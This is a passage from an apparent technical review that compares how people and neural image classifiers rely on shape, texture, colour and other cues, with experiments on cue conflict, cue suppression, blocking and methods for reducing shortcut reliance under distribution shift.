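The best-known comparison between people and image classifiers concerns shape and texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) first reduced objects to silhouettes or edges and found that networks did much worse than people. Because silhouettes are unfamiliar to a network trained on photographs, the researchers then made more natural-looking pictures whose cues conflicted, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

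The researchers used style transfer, which gives one picture the surface appearance of another, to produce 1,280 cue-conflict images in 16 categories. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and clicked on a category. The instructions said there was no right answer and didn't mention shape or texture.

Among answers that matched either the image's shape or its texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time. ResNet-50 chose it 22.1% of the time, and three other convolutional networks, which process an image through small local filters, chose it between 17.2% and 42.9% of the time. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged that many of the images seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

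ResNet-50's design does not make it prefer texture. When Geirhos and colleagues trained the same network on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random artworks, so that texture no longer predicted the label, it classified images by shape 81% of the time. A network has less need of shape to classify ordinary ImageNet pictures. One limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels had the right label among its top five guesses for 70% of them, but for only 10% of the repainted ones.

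Later critics questioned whether the conflict images gave the two cues an equal chance. Burgert and colleagues raise three objections:

- The texture also contains colour and pieces of shape, so a "texture" answer may be due to something else.
- Style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, which gives it far more of the picture.
- People answered by clicking on icons that showed the outline of each category, which may have nudged them towards shape.

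Direct evidence supports the second objection. *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) replaced the background of each conflict image with white, then gradually restored the texture. ResNet-50's preference for texture rose in proportion to the amount restored. This matches Hermann and colleagues' finding that networks tend to follow whichever cue takes up more pixels.

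The gap between people and networks also depends on how much shape information a picture contains. In *Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently*, Cutler, Baumel and colleagues (2026) put the wrong textures on computer models of objects and rendered them from many viewpoints. People recognised the shapes much better than any network did, but their lead was smaller when the pictures included shading and attached shadows than when only the outline showed the shape. Shading helped people mainly with unusual viewpoints and networks mainly with standard ones. Cutler and colleagues argue that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional form, while networks treat it as another surface pattern. If so, a person and a network can depend on the same cue but use it differently.

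### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict test with a suppression test. They used 50 photographs from each of 16 categories and made four altered versions of each one:

- For global shape, they cut the picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces.
- For local shape, they did the same with a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up an object's parts.
- For texture, they smoothed fine detail with a filter that largely preserves edges.
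- For colour, they turned the picture grey.

Twenty people each saw only one version of any photograph, for 200 milliseconds. They chose from an alphabetical list of category names instead of icons, and could also answer "not clear". The table gives the accuracy of people and some of the networks as a percentage of their original accuracy, which was between 86% and 97% in every case.

| | Global shape suppressed | Local shape suppressed | Texture suppressed | Colour suppressed |
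|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 94.9 | 64.7 | 92.5 | 96.9 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ConvNeXtV2 and EfficientNet are convolutional networks, and ViT is a vision transformer. CLIP is also a transformer, but it was trained to match pictures with captions.

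People lost less accuracy than any of the 12 networks in every column, so their reliance on cues looks more redundant for familiar objects. But people's advantage over some networks is much smaller than over others. CLIP stayed within three points of people throughout, and a modern training recipe more than doubled the share of accuracy that ResNet-50 kept without local shape. The claim that networks in general use fewer cues than people is too broad, even for this one task.

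Burgert and colleagues conclude that ordinary convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent bias towards texture. That conclusion needs more caution because it relies on comparing different columns, and shuffling 36 pieces may damage a picture more than smoothing it does. Comparing people with networks within a column is safer because both saw the same altered pictures.

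Even within a column, a small loss doesn't prove redundancy, because someone who relied on a cue that none of the four alterations affected would also lose little. Burgert and colleagues also note that no alteration removes a cue completely, and that shuffling introduces artificial edges between the pieces. Some of the pretrained networks had been trained on pictures with blocks missing, which may partly explain their resistance to shuffling. Most of the photographs were ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with the highest confidence, and the people saw them only briefly.

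Results on shuffled pictures also vary between studies. A review, *What Do Visual Neural Networks Learn?* (2025), gives randomly rearranging patches as an example of a change that disrupts people but can leave networks unaffected. Burgert and colleagues found the opposite with the 6 by 6 grid. The size of the pieces and the choice of network may explain the difference, but the disagreement is a reason not to rely heavily on any one alteration.

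The cues a model relies on also depend on the task. When Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on other kinds of image, it depended more on colour for medical pictures and more on texture for aerial and satellite ones. They had no human results for these tasks, so the comparison with people covers only everyday objects.

### What a shape-to-texture ratio hides

The score on the conflict test is usually the number of shape answers divided by the total number of shape and texture answers. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that this ratio can make very different models look the same. A model that recognises 8% of the shapes and 2% of the textures scores 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. A model that recognises 80% of the shapes and 20% of the textures gets the same score, though it makes ten times as much use of both cues. The score can also rise when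 texture recognition gets worse, even if shape recognition doesn't improve.

Their alternative, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate pictures. It has 6,000 pictures in 20 categories, half of them easiest to recognise by shape (such as hourglasses) and half by texture (such as strawberries). For each picture, the test records how high the right label ranks among all the labels the model can give. The model's sensitivity to a cue is then the average of 1/rank:

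sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ 1/*r*<sub>i</sub>,

where *N* is the number of pictures and *r*<sub>i</sub> is the rank of the right label for picture *i*. If the right labels for three pictures rank first, second and fourth, the sensitivity is (1 + 0.5 + 0.25)/3 = 0.58. Because there is a separate score for each cue, a model can score high on both or low on both.

Kim and colleagues also asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in pictures from both tests. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more often than chance would produce and 1 when they always agree:

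| | Agreement on shape | Agreement on texture |
|---|---|---|
| Original conflict images | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| REFINED-BIAS | 0.98 | 0.80 |

Agreement on the original textures was low, so the famous result that people chose shape 95.9% of the time may be partly due to their often not being able to tell what the texture was. If so, it is little evidence of how much people use a texture they can recognise.

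Some of the networks' results change too. ResNet-50's preference for texture falls from 0.77 on the conflict images to 0.49 on the new ones, which is almost no preference. When Kim and colleagues stored the weights of ResNets with fewer and fewer bits, the networks' preference for shape appeared to grow on the conflict test, but they were becoming less sensitive to both shape and texture.

On average, the convolutional networks in the study ranked the right label first for 46% of the shape pictures and 63% of the texture pictures. So ordinary image networks can use either cue alone, and are not simply texture detectors. These results are evidence about which cues are sufficient, but they don't measure how much worse a network does when a cue is removed from an ordinary photograph. The shape and texture pictures also come from different categories, so the difference between the scores may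 partly reflect how hard those categories are. Kim and colleagues add that their shape pictures may miss some three-dimensional information and that traces of shape may remain in the textures.

### When people learn only one cue

People seem to use far fewer cues when they have to learn a category from scratch. In *Feature blindness*, Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022) invented five categories of object, each made of coloured patches arranged in five segments. The arrangement of the segments gave each category its shape. A second cue also identified the category. Depending on the experiment, this was the location and colour of one patch, the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

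Each experiment had 25 participants, who saw 300 training pictures for one second each and were told the right answer after every guess. In between, they took tests with the same four conditions as the toy task. Random guessing would give 20% accuracy.

With both cues present, average accuracy ranged from 70% to 89%, so people had learned the categories. But in three of the four experiments they were at chance when they had only the second cue. In separate experiments, new groups of ten people trained on each of these cues without any useful shape:

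| Second cue | Accuracy on this cue after training with shape | Accuracy after training without shape |
|---|---|---|
| Location and colour of one patch | Chance | 17.5% (chance) |
| Colour of one segment | Chance | 21.5% (chance) |
| Average patch size | Chance | 52.4% |
| Colour of the whole figure | Depended on the person | 98.7% |

People failed to learn the patch and segment cues even when there was nothing else to learn (right-hand column). They still failed when Malhotra and colleagues told them what to look for, gave them three seconds per picture and offered more money. Those two experiments therefore show a limit on what people can learn, not that one good cue stops them from learning another.

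Patch size is better evidence of narrow reliance because people could learn it to some extent but performed at chance on it when shape was also available. However, the groups without shape had more practice, with 500 training pictures instead of 300.

The clearest case is the colour of the whole figure. People who had only this cue reached 94% accuracy within 100 training pictures. When shape was also available, 12 of 25 people relied mainly on shape, 13 relied mainly on colour, and almost nobody used both. The group average looked like a mixture of the two cues because it combined people who used shape with people who used colour.

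Malhotra and colleagues then removed the useful shape from a fifth of the training pictures, which made the second cue the better predictor. People still performed at chance on the patch, segment and size cues. In the colour experiment, 7 people still relied on shape and 18 on colour. Perfect use of shape would have given only 84% accuracy in training, because people would have had to guess on a fifth of the pictures (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Some people thus kept a narrow rule that lowered their accuracy, much like Shah and colleagues' networks when the easy cue was noisy.

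When both cues were equally predictive, a ResNet-50 that learned the same categories favoured the second cue but was also above chance on shape in three of the four experiments, so it was less narrow than people in this respect. When the second cue became more predictive, the network relied on it almost exclusively. It could also learn each of the four second cues alone. The network had advantages over the people, since it trained on 2,000 pictures until it stopped improving and did not have to hold several colours in working memory. Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people settle for one cue because learning a second takes mental effort.

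### Blocking

Psychologists had already found that learning one cue can prevent animals from learning another. In the late 1960s, Leon Kamin taught rats that a noise predicted a shock, then paired the noise with a light before the same shock. The rats later showed little fear of the light alone. Rats trained with the noise and light together from the start did fear the light. Kamin called this effect *blocking*. Some later attempts to reproduce it have failed.

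In 1972, Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule that explains it. After each trial, the strength *V*<sub>i</sub> of the association between a cue and the outcome changes by

Δ*V*<sub>i</sub> = α<sub>i</sub>β(λ − Σ*V*).

Here α<sub>i</sub> is how noticeable the cue is, β is a learning rate that depends on the outcome, and λ is the greatest strength the outcome can support. Σ*V* is the sum over every cue present on that trial. The term in brackets is the part of the outcome that the animal did not expect, and it is the same for every cue.

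Suppose λ is 1 and αβ is 0.2 for both cues. After 16 trials with the noise alone, the noise has a strength of 1 − 0.8<sup>16</sup> = 0.97, so the shock is hardly a surprise. Eight more trials with noise and light together give the light a strength of only 0.014. Without the earlier training, the same eight trials would have given it 0.49.

This is similar to gradient starvation. When cues are either present or absent, the learning rule is the same as gradient descent on the squared error of a linear model. Animals and networks may therefore come to rely on few cues for similar reasons.

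The rule doesn't fully explain Malhotra and colleagues' results. Most people learned either shape or colour, whereas the rule predicts that a typical person would learn some of both, because two cues that appear together from the start should share the strength in proportion to how noticeable each one is. The rule also predicts that when shape is missing from a fifth of the pictures, colour will eventually take all the strength, because colour alone predicts the category on those pictures. Seven people had not switched by the end, though 300 pictures may have been too few. Selective attention, or a lifetime of naming things by their shape, probably matters as well as shared error.

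### A one-octave channel

People also use only certain levels of detail, even with familiar objects. Vision researchers describe detail by its *spatial frequency*, the number of light-dark cycles that fit across an image. Low frequencies carry broad patches of light and dark, and high frequencies carry fine detail. An octave is a doubling of frequency.

In *Spatial-frequency channels, shape bias, and adversarial robustness*, Subramanian, Sizikova and colleagues (2023) added noise to grey, low-contrast photographs, one frequency band at a time, to find out which frequencies matter. For each band, they measured how much noise reduced accuracy to 50%. They fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results and defined the width of the "channel" as the curve's width at half its height.

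The channel was one octave wide for the 14 people, the same width earlier studies found for letters and simple striped patterns. For the 76 networks, it ranged from 2.3 octaves to almost 6. Noise at frequencies that did not affect people could therefore disrupt the networks.

By this measure, people rely on a narrower part of the input than networks do. But a network with a wide channel isn't necessarily using the bands redundantly. If it were, noise in one band would do little harm. A network that fails when *any* of several bands is noisy is more like the joint rule in the toy task.

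People can still get several cues from a narrow channel. A single octave can contain an object's outline, its parts and some of its texture, so a person could lose one of these and still recognise the object from the others. The results also depend on the method. Subramanian and colleagues note that, for people, filtering frequencies out of an image gives different results from masking them with noise. Noise can also harm a network by producing false evidence at frequencies the network didn't need for the original picture.

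### Familiar and new categories

Separating familiar from new categories resolves most of the conflict between these findings. In the sound-localisation and cue-suppression experiments, people did things they had practised for years. They had heard voices in echoing rooms and seen dogs in the dark or half hidden behind furniture. These conditions weaken or remove a cue, so someone who relied on that cue alone would make mistakes and have a reason to learn another. In Malhotra and colleagues' first experiments, by contrast, shape was always present and always indicated the correct category, so people had no reason to learn a second cue.

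Francl and McDermott's networks support this explanation, because changing only the training environment changed which cues they learned to use. Researchers could run a similar test on people by teaching them the artificial objects over several weeks and occasionally hiding the shape or the colour. If experience teaches people to use redundant cues, those who relied on one cue at first should gradually learn to use either.

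Experience probably isn't the whole explanation. Even when Malhotra and colleagues removed the useful shape from a fifth of the pictures, people didn't learn the patch, segment or size cues. Limits on attention and memory seem to stop people from learning some cues, at least within a few hundred trials. Networks don't have the same limits, which is one reason they can use patterns in a twentieth of the pixels when people can't.

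The number of cues people use therefore varies, so it doesn't set a fixed standard for models. Someone who had just learned to sort the toy task's red circles from its blue squares would probably follow the shape rule or the colour rule, but the same person recognising a duck would be closer to the either-cue rule.

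## Whether spreading reliance over more cues helps under shift

Because there is no fixed human standard to copy, the case for relying on more cues depends on whether doing so improves results. The most direct tests train a model to use more cues, or different ones, and then measure its accuracy on data where a cue has failed. Most of these tests date from 2021 and 2022 and used image networks that are small by current standards, so the exact scores are now mainly of historical interest. The explanations for the results are still useful, and work from 2025 and 2026 revisits several of them.

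### Training models to differ

Retraining a network with a new random seed doesn't usually stop it from choosing the easiest cue. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, therefore trained many classifiers at once and penalised them for being alike. They compared the classifiers by their input gradients, which describe how a model's output responds to small changes in each part of its input. At each training example, the loss is

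Σ<sub>i</sub> *R*<sub>i</sub> + λ Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> ∇*g*<sub>i</sub> · ∇*g*<sub>j</sub>,

where *R*<sub>i</sub> is the ordinary classification loss of model *i*, ∇*g*<sub>i</sub> is its input gradient, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The first term makes every model fit the training data. The second makes the models' answers diverge on inputs some way from that data, where the training labels no longer determine the answer.

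In a linear version of the toy task, a model that uses only shape has the gradient (1, 0) and one that uses only colour has (0, 1), so their dot product is 0. Two models that weight both cues equally each have the gradient (½, ½), so their dot product is ½. The first pair therefore has a lower penalty, which means the method favours a varied set of models that each use one cue over models that each use both.

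To test this, Teney and colleagues joined four small pictures into a collage, with one picture each from collections of handwritten digits, house numbers, clothing and photographs. In training, each quarter was enough to determine which of two classes the collage belonged to. Each test then made three of the quarters random. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each collection, where guessing scores 50%:

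| Training | Digits | House numbers | Clothing | Photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 96 models with the penalty | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Only this quarter informative in training | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

All the ordinary models used only the digit. The penalty produced models that used the other three quarters, though each model was typically good at only one of them. The training data can't help in choosing between these models because all four quarters predict its labels. Teney and colleagues suggest using a small labelled sample from after the shift, or asking an expert to look at which part of the picture each model responds to.

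The gains were smaller on photographs of people in action. The training pictures paired each of six activities with a typical place, such as climbing with rock faces, and the test pictures showed the activities elsewhere, such as climbing on ice. With 64 models, the penalty raised the best model's accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Teney and colleagues picked the best model by its test score, so that gain depends on a perfect choice. Without any selection, the models' average accuracy rose from 62.0% to 64.4%, and the accuracy of their combined vote rose from 63.1% to 66.1%.

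They also trained on three of four picture styles (paintings, cartoons, photographs and sketches) and tested on the fourth. The average model gained 0.9 percentage points and the best gained 1.3. The model that did best on paintings also beat its ordinary counterpart at detecting horses and people in a separate collection, so its advantage wasn't just luck on one test set.

### Penalties on a single model

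A simpler approach tries to stop one cue from dominating within a single model. Pezeshki and colleagues proposed spectral decoupling to counter gradient starvation. This penalty adds the squared size of the network's output scores to the loss, so the network gains less from becoming more confident through an easy cue.

In Teney and colleagues' comparison, spectral decoupling helped on the activity pictures about as much as training a varied collection did, with an average accuracy of 64.3%. It made no difference on the collages, where the models still used only the digit, and it did not improve the average model on paintings.

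The linear example of gradient starvation suggests one reason why the penalty sometimes fails. The two cues in that example always vary together, so the penalty would limit the margin, but the strong cue would still contribute nine tenths of it. A penalty on the output can change the balance between cues only if they vary separately in the training data.

Shamsi and colleagues later applied the penalty on similar gradients to larger pretrained models, using it to keep adapted copies of an image model different from one another. They tested ResNet-50, a vision transformer and CLIP, adapting each without labels to damaged or otherwise shifted pictures. Of the methods they tried for keeping the copies different, penalising similar gradients stabilised adaptation best. The gains over adapting a single copy were 3–4% when several kinds of damage were mixed, 2–3% when pictures arrived one at a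 time, and 1–2.5% when the mix of classes changed. These gains are modest, like those on the activity pictures.

### Combining shape and texture models

In *Combining Diverse Feature Priors*, Jain, Tsipras and Mądry (2021) chose in advance which cues each model could use, rather than leaving the choice to a penalty. They trained shape models on pictures reduced to edges, and built texture models from a network that processes only small patches. On a dataset of everyday objects, the correlation between a shape model's and a texture model's correctness on each picture was only 0.21, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same type with different seeds. A vote between a shape model and a texture model reached 61.4% accuracy, compared with 58.2% for two shape models.

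That vote was tested on familiar data. To test a shift, Jain and colleagues gave each of the ten classes its own colour tint in the training pictures and removed the tints from the test pictures. The shape model, whose input contained little of the tint, scored 56.0%. A standard network trained on the whole picture scored 14.0%, so access to one more cue lowered accuracy by 42 percentage points. Combining the shape and texture models in a vote gave lower accuracy than the shape model alone, because the texture model had also learned the tint.

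*Co-training* worked better than a vote. It needs a supply of unlabelled pictures, which in this experiment had no tints:

1. Train a shape model and a texture model on the labelled pictures.
2. Let each model label the unlabelled pictures, and pool the labels that either model is most confident about.
3. Retrain both models on the pool, then repeat with a larger share of the unlabelled pictures.

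A standard network then learns from the final pool. Jain and colleagues compared this method with self-training, in which a model learns only from its own labels. They also used both methods to classify photographs of faces by gender. All the women in the labelled faces were blond and none of the men were, but hair colour and gender were unrelated in the unlabelled and test faces.

| Model | Tinted objects | Faces |
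|---|---|---|
| Texture model, self-trained | 13.5% | 64.9% |
| Shape model, self-trained | 57.3% | 85.7% |
| Texture model, co-trained | 55.3% | 91.4% |
| Shape model, co-trained | 57.7% | 89.6% |
| Standard network taught by the shape model alone | 57.8% | 86.6% |
| Standard network taught by both models | 57.9% | 92.0% |

On the tinted objects, the shape model improved the texture model a great deal, but the texture model barely improved the shape model. The final network did no better than one taught by the shape model alone, so the benefit came from passing a good cue to a model that had learned a bad one. On the faces, the texture model had also learned something useful besides hair colour, and combining the two models added 5.4 points. More cues therefore helped when the second model contributed a stable cue. In both cases, the unlabelled pictures exposed the unstable cue, but a developer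 might not have such pictures.

### Joining the results of several training runs

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, found a benefit from runs that differed only in their random seeds. They define the value of a representation Φ by *C*<sub>P</sub>(Φ), the lowest expected loss that a linear classifier can reach from it on data with the distribution *P*. They prove that if two representations both achieve the lowest possible loss on *P*, joining them gains nothing there:

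*C*<sub>P</sub>(Φ<sub>1</sub> ∪ Φ<sub>2</sub>) = *C*<sub>P</sub>(Φ<sub>1</sub>) = *C*<sub>P</sub>(Φ<sub>2</sub>).

Suppose one run of the toy task keeps only shape and another keeps only colour. Each representation gives perfect accuracy on the original distribution, and so does the joined one. This equality can fail on a different distribution. If the squares become red, the joined representation still contains shape, which the colour run discarded.

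A test of this on real networks used copies of ResNet-50 trained separately on ImageNet. For each new task, a linear classifier was then fitted to the copies' combined final features. The new tasks included telling species apart in iNaturalist and sorting small photographs into 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

| Network | ImageNet | iNaturalist | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 75.6% | 37.9% | 73.2% |
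| One network 16 times as large | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% |
| Four copies trained as one network | 75.6% | 41.9% | 74.1% |
| Four copies trained separately | 78.2% | 46.6% | 78.2% |
| Ten copies trained separately | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% |

The large network matched the ten copies on ImageNet but fell 11 points behind on iNaturalist, so size alone doesn't explain the gain. Training four copies as one network also gave a smaller gain. Zhang and Bottou found that this network relied almost entirely on one copy, as gradient starvation would suggest. Most of the advantage also disappeared when they updated all the joined features together on a new task, but updating each copy separately before joining them preserved it.

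In a related experiment, joining five snapshots from a single run worked about as well as joining five runs, so the network had evidently found useful features during training and later dropped them. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, can similarly make a network lose useful features. It raised a ResNet-18's accuracy on the ten-class CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9%, but when the network's features were reused for CIFAR-100, accuracy was 29.2% with the penalty and 49.7% without it.

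These new tasks come with labelled examples for fitting the classifier, so they test which information a network has kept, not whether it would use that information after a shift without new labels. Zhang and Bottou came closer to testing this when they trained networks to detect tumours in images from three hospitals and tested them on images from another. Starting from the joined features of 20 runs raised accuracy from 66.6% to 76.5% and reduced the standard deviation between repeats from 9.8 points to 0.5. Adding a training method related to invariant risk minimisation made almost no further difference.

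Zhang and Bottou didn't identify the cues behind these gains. Twenty runs might have found different cues, or they might have measured the same ones more reliably. The drop in variation between repeats fits either explanation. Removing one cue at a time from the hospital images could distinguish between them.

### Retraining only the last layer

A classifier's last layer multiplies each feature from the earlier layers by a weight and adds up the results. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) used this structure to test whether networks fail because they never learned the stable cue or because they give it too little weight.

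They trained a network in the ordinary way, then replaced its last layer with a new one fitted on a small set of examples in which the unstable cue no longer predicted the label. For Waterbirds, this set had equal numbers of all four combinations of bird and background. The earlier layers stayed the same, so the new layer could only use features the network already had.

The next table covers Waterbirds, CelebA and two text tasks. In the first text task, the network classifies how two sentences relate, and the unstable cue is words such as "no", which often accompany contradictions. In the second, it detects toxic comments, and the unstable cue is mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. "Worst group" is the accuracy on the combination of label and unstable cue where the network is least accurate. "Average" is the mean accuracy across groups, weighted by their share of the training data.

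| Task | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour in CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Sentence pairs | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Since the earlier layers hadn't changed, the networks must have encoded the stable cues all along. In these cases, much of the problem was how the last layer used them.

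A network that relies on one easy cue can still have learned another well enough to use, contrary to the fragility view's explanation. Kirichenko and colleagues trained one network on Waterbirds pictures in which every bird was in its usual setting. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test pictures but 94% when they replaced the background with plain grey. The network could recognise the birds, but misleading backgrounds led it to the wrong answer.

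Its scores for a whole picture were also close to the sum of its separate scores for the bird and the background. The 9-to-1 linear model behaved the same way, and it answered correctly when the strong cue was blank but not when it was reversed. Suppressing the background alone would have made both models look safe.

The Waterbirds network had already trained on ImageNet, where it could have learned about birds, so Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks from scratch. They used joined pictures like those of Shah and colleagues, with a handwritten digit as the easy cue. When the digit was right in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the harder cue almost as well as a network trained on that cue alone. When the digit was always right, this still worked if the harder cue was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it was a photograph of a car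 or truck. The claim that networks fail to learn the harder cue holds best in the extreme case that Shah and colleagues studied, where the easy cue is always right and the other is much harder.

Last-layer retraining, however, moves a model's reliance from an unstable cue to a stable one, as the third position recommends, rather than spreading it over more cues. The background predicts nothing in the balanced examples, so the new layer doesn't learn to use it. Average accuracy fell in all four tasks because the old cue had been useful on familiar data. The method also requires someone to know which cue is unstable and to collect examples in which it doesn't predict the label.

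Correcting for one cue also doesn't correct for the others. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* cites the finding that suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on others, and notes that the problem is harder when the other shortcuts are unknown. For example, a developer who balances bird pictures by background might leave a link between species and camera angle. The new last layer could then give the camera angle more weight, and the balanced test set wouldn't reveal it.

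Some faults also lie in layers before the last one. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet pictures repainted in random styles. The network's share of shape answers on the conflict test rose from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% for a network trained on repainted pictures from the start.

### When a strong shortcut helps

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) reports a case in which the usual advice, to balance the training data so that the shortcut no longer predicts the label, gave the worst results. Chou and Hoang trained small transformers to classify the sum of five whole numbers from 0 to 19 as odd or even. The shortcut was whether the largest number was odd or even.

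They varied the share of training examples in which the shortcut gave the right answer, and trained each kind of model with 30 random seeds. A run counted as a success if, at any check during training, the model was right on all 2,048 test lists where the shortcut was wrong.

| Shortcut right in training | One layer, one attention head | Two layers, two attention heads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% of runs succeeded | 0% |
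| 70% | 7% | 43% |
| 90% | 0% | 77% |

Chou and Hoang propose that the shortcut saturates. As in gradient starvation, the examples it gets right stop contributing much to the updates. Most of the remaining training signal then comes from the exceptions, which only the correct rule fits.

The size of this effect can be calculated for the logistic loss. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, a model that uses nothing else minimizes its loss by giving its answer a probability of 0.9. Each ordinary example then contributes an error of 0.1 to the gradient, and each exception contributes 0.9, nine times as much. If the shortcut is right half the time, both contribute 0.5. Chou and Hoang measured similar ratios in one-layer models. At the end of training, the gradient from exceptions was 8.8 times as large as the gradient from ordinary examples when the shortcut was right 90% of the time, and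 about equal when it was right half the time. For the two-layer models, the ratio in the 90% condition averaged 16.8, with wide variation between runs.

But the one-layer models failed despite a strong signal from the exceptions, so the signal isn't enough by itself. Chou and Hoang suggest that a model also needs the capacity to reorganise around the correct rule. They observed this reorganisation in successful runs but didn't intervene on the gradients, so their evidence for the mechanism is correlational.

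Shortcut learning also doesn't explain the failure at 50%, because the shortcut carries no information there. The two-layer models didn't learn the sum rule. A partly reliable shortcut may help get training started on a hard task. LaBonte and Muthukumar's formula for learning the XOR rule fits this idea. It gives a growth rate of 0.40 when one example in ten is an exception, 0.36 when three in ten are, and zero when half are. Their task and network were different, so the agreement may be a coincidence.

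With stronger weight decay, 21 of 30 two-layer runs reached a perfect score in the 90% condition, but 15 of them later returned to nearly full reliance on the shortcut. Puli and colleagues' linear model also shows that exceptions can lead a model to memorise noise instead of learning a better rule. Unbalancing real training data based on these results would be premature.

### Whether simplicity is the problem

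If simplicity bias causes models to rely on few cues, weakening it might be a general remedy. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, tested this by changing the activation function, the formula that each unit in a network applies to its input. They replaced the common ReLU activation, which favours simple functions, with a new one designed by a search procedure for each of more than 20 data sets. The search kept whichever activation made freshly trained networks most accurate on held-out data.

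The measure of a trained network's complexity was the sum of all the changes in its output along a straight line from one training example to another. A function that rises and falls repeatedly scores higher than one that changes once.

For image classification, the search found little improvement over ReLU, and when it started from ReLU it produced a function very similar to GELU, a widely used smooth variant. On 16 tabular datasets, ordinary networks usually did worse than decision trees, and the new activations closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied across datasets. Teney and colleagues conclude that a preference for simple functions helps on some tasks and hurts on others.

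They also returned to pictures that join a digit and a photograph. A ReLU network used only the digit and was at chance on the photograph. One new activation function shifted the network towards the photograph and another towards the digit, so gradient descent doesn't make the preference unavoidable. However, the search for activation functions needed validation pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, and the network still went back to relying mainly on the digit if training continued long enough.

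These experiments used small networks and measured the complexity of a function, not the number of cues it uses. A complicated rule can depend on a single cue, such as a slab cue that requires several thresholds. Weakening simplicity bias can therefore change which cue a network learns without making the network rely on more cues.

### Correlations across many models

Correlational studies can cover many more models than these experiments, but they are weaker evidence about causes. Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), in *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, compared 48 versions of ResNet-50 that differed only in their training. The training methods included using altered pictures, modern training recipes and adversarial training, which uses inputs changed on purpose to cause mistakes. With the architecture fixed, many correlations from earlier studies disappeared.

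One study measured each model's preference for shape over texture and its ability to use coarse or fine detail, then checked whether these correlated with accuracy on familiar pictures, damaged pictures, sketches and other unusual renderings, and adversarial attacks. None of these measures explained accuracy across all four. Models with a stronger preference for shape were less accurate on familiar pictures. Among models without adversarial training, those with a stronger preference for shape recognized unusual renderings somewhat better but were no better on damaged pictures.

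Among the adversarially trained models, those that divided their answers about equally between shape and texture did best on unusual renderings and attacks. This may not be because of the balance, since the strength of the adversarial training varied along with the preference and may be the real cause. Models that were better at using fine detail were more accurate on everything except adversarial attacks, though the gains levelled off. Gavrikov and Keuper warn that fine detail may contain shortcuts that these test sets share.

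REFINED-BIAS scores how well a model uses shape separately from how well it uses texture, since a preference for shape doesn't show either. Across 32 versions of ResNet-50, Kim and colleagues found that models that were more accurate on ImageNet were also more sensitive to both shape and texture. The same held within two families of large pretrained models, OpenCLIP and DINOv2. Training on pictures with masked regions, or on mixtures of two pictures, raised both sensitivities, while adversarial training raised neither.

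This is the broadest evidence that better models use more cues, but "better" here means more accurate on ImageNet, which is familiar data. It doesn't show that such models lose less when a cue fails. Both measurements also depend on choosing the right ImageNet label, so a model that is generally better at this would probably score higher on both. A stronger test would compare models with equal ImageNet accuracy but different sensitivities, and measure how much accuracy each one loses when shape or texture becomes misleading.

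## Whether more human-like models are more robust

Becoming more like people and using more cues are different changes to a model, and either can happen without the other. Suppose someone sorts the toy task's red circles and blue squares by shape alone. The shape rule then matches that person on every kind of test picture. The either-cue rule is more redundant but a worse match, because it classifies a red smudge correctly where the person can only guess. If the person could use either cue, the either-cue rule would be the better match.

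So even if human-like models turn out to be more robust, it may not be because they use more cues. They might use better cues, or the training that made them human-like might have helped in some other way.

### Measures of human-likeness

*Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* distinguishes research that compares the behavior of people and networks from research that compares their representations. In the odd-one-out test, which mixes the two, people see three pictures and pick the one least like the others. Researchers then find the two pictures that a network represents most similarly and count the third as its choice. Random guessing would match people's choices 33.3% of the time. The test shows whether a network groups things as people do, but not which cues produced the grouping. For example, a network might place a dog near a fish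 because of their eyes, their outlines or both.

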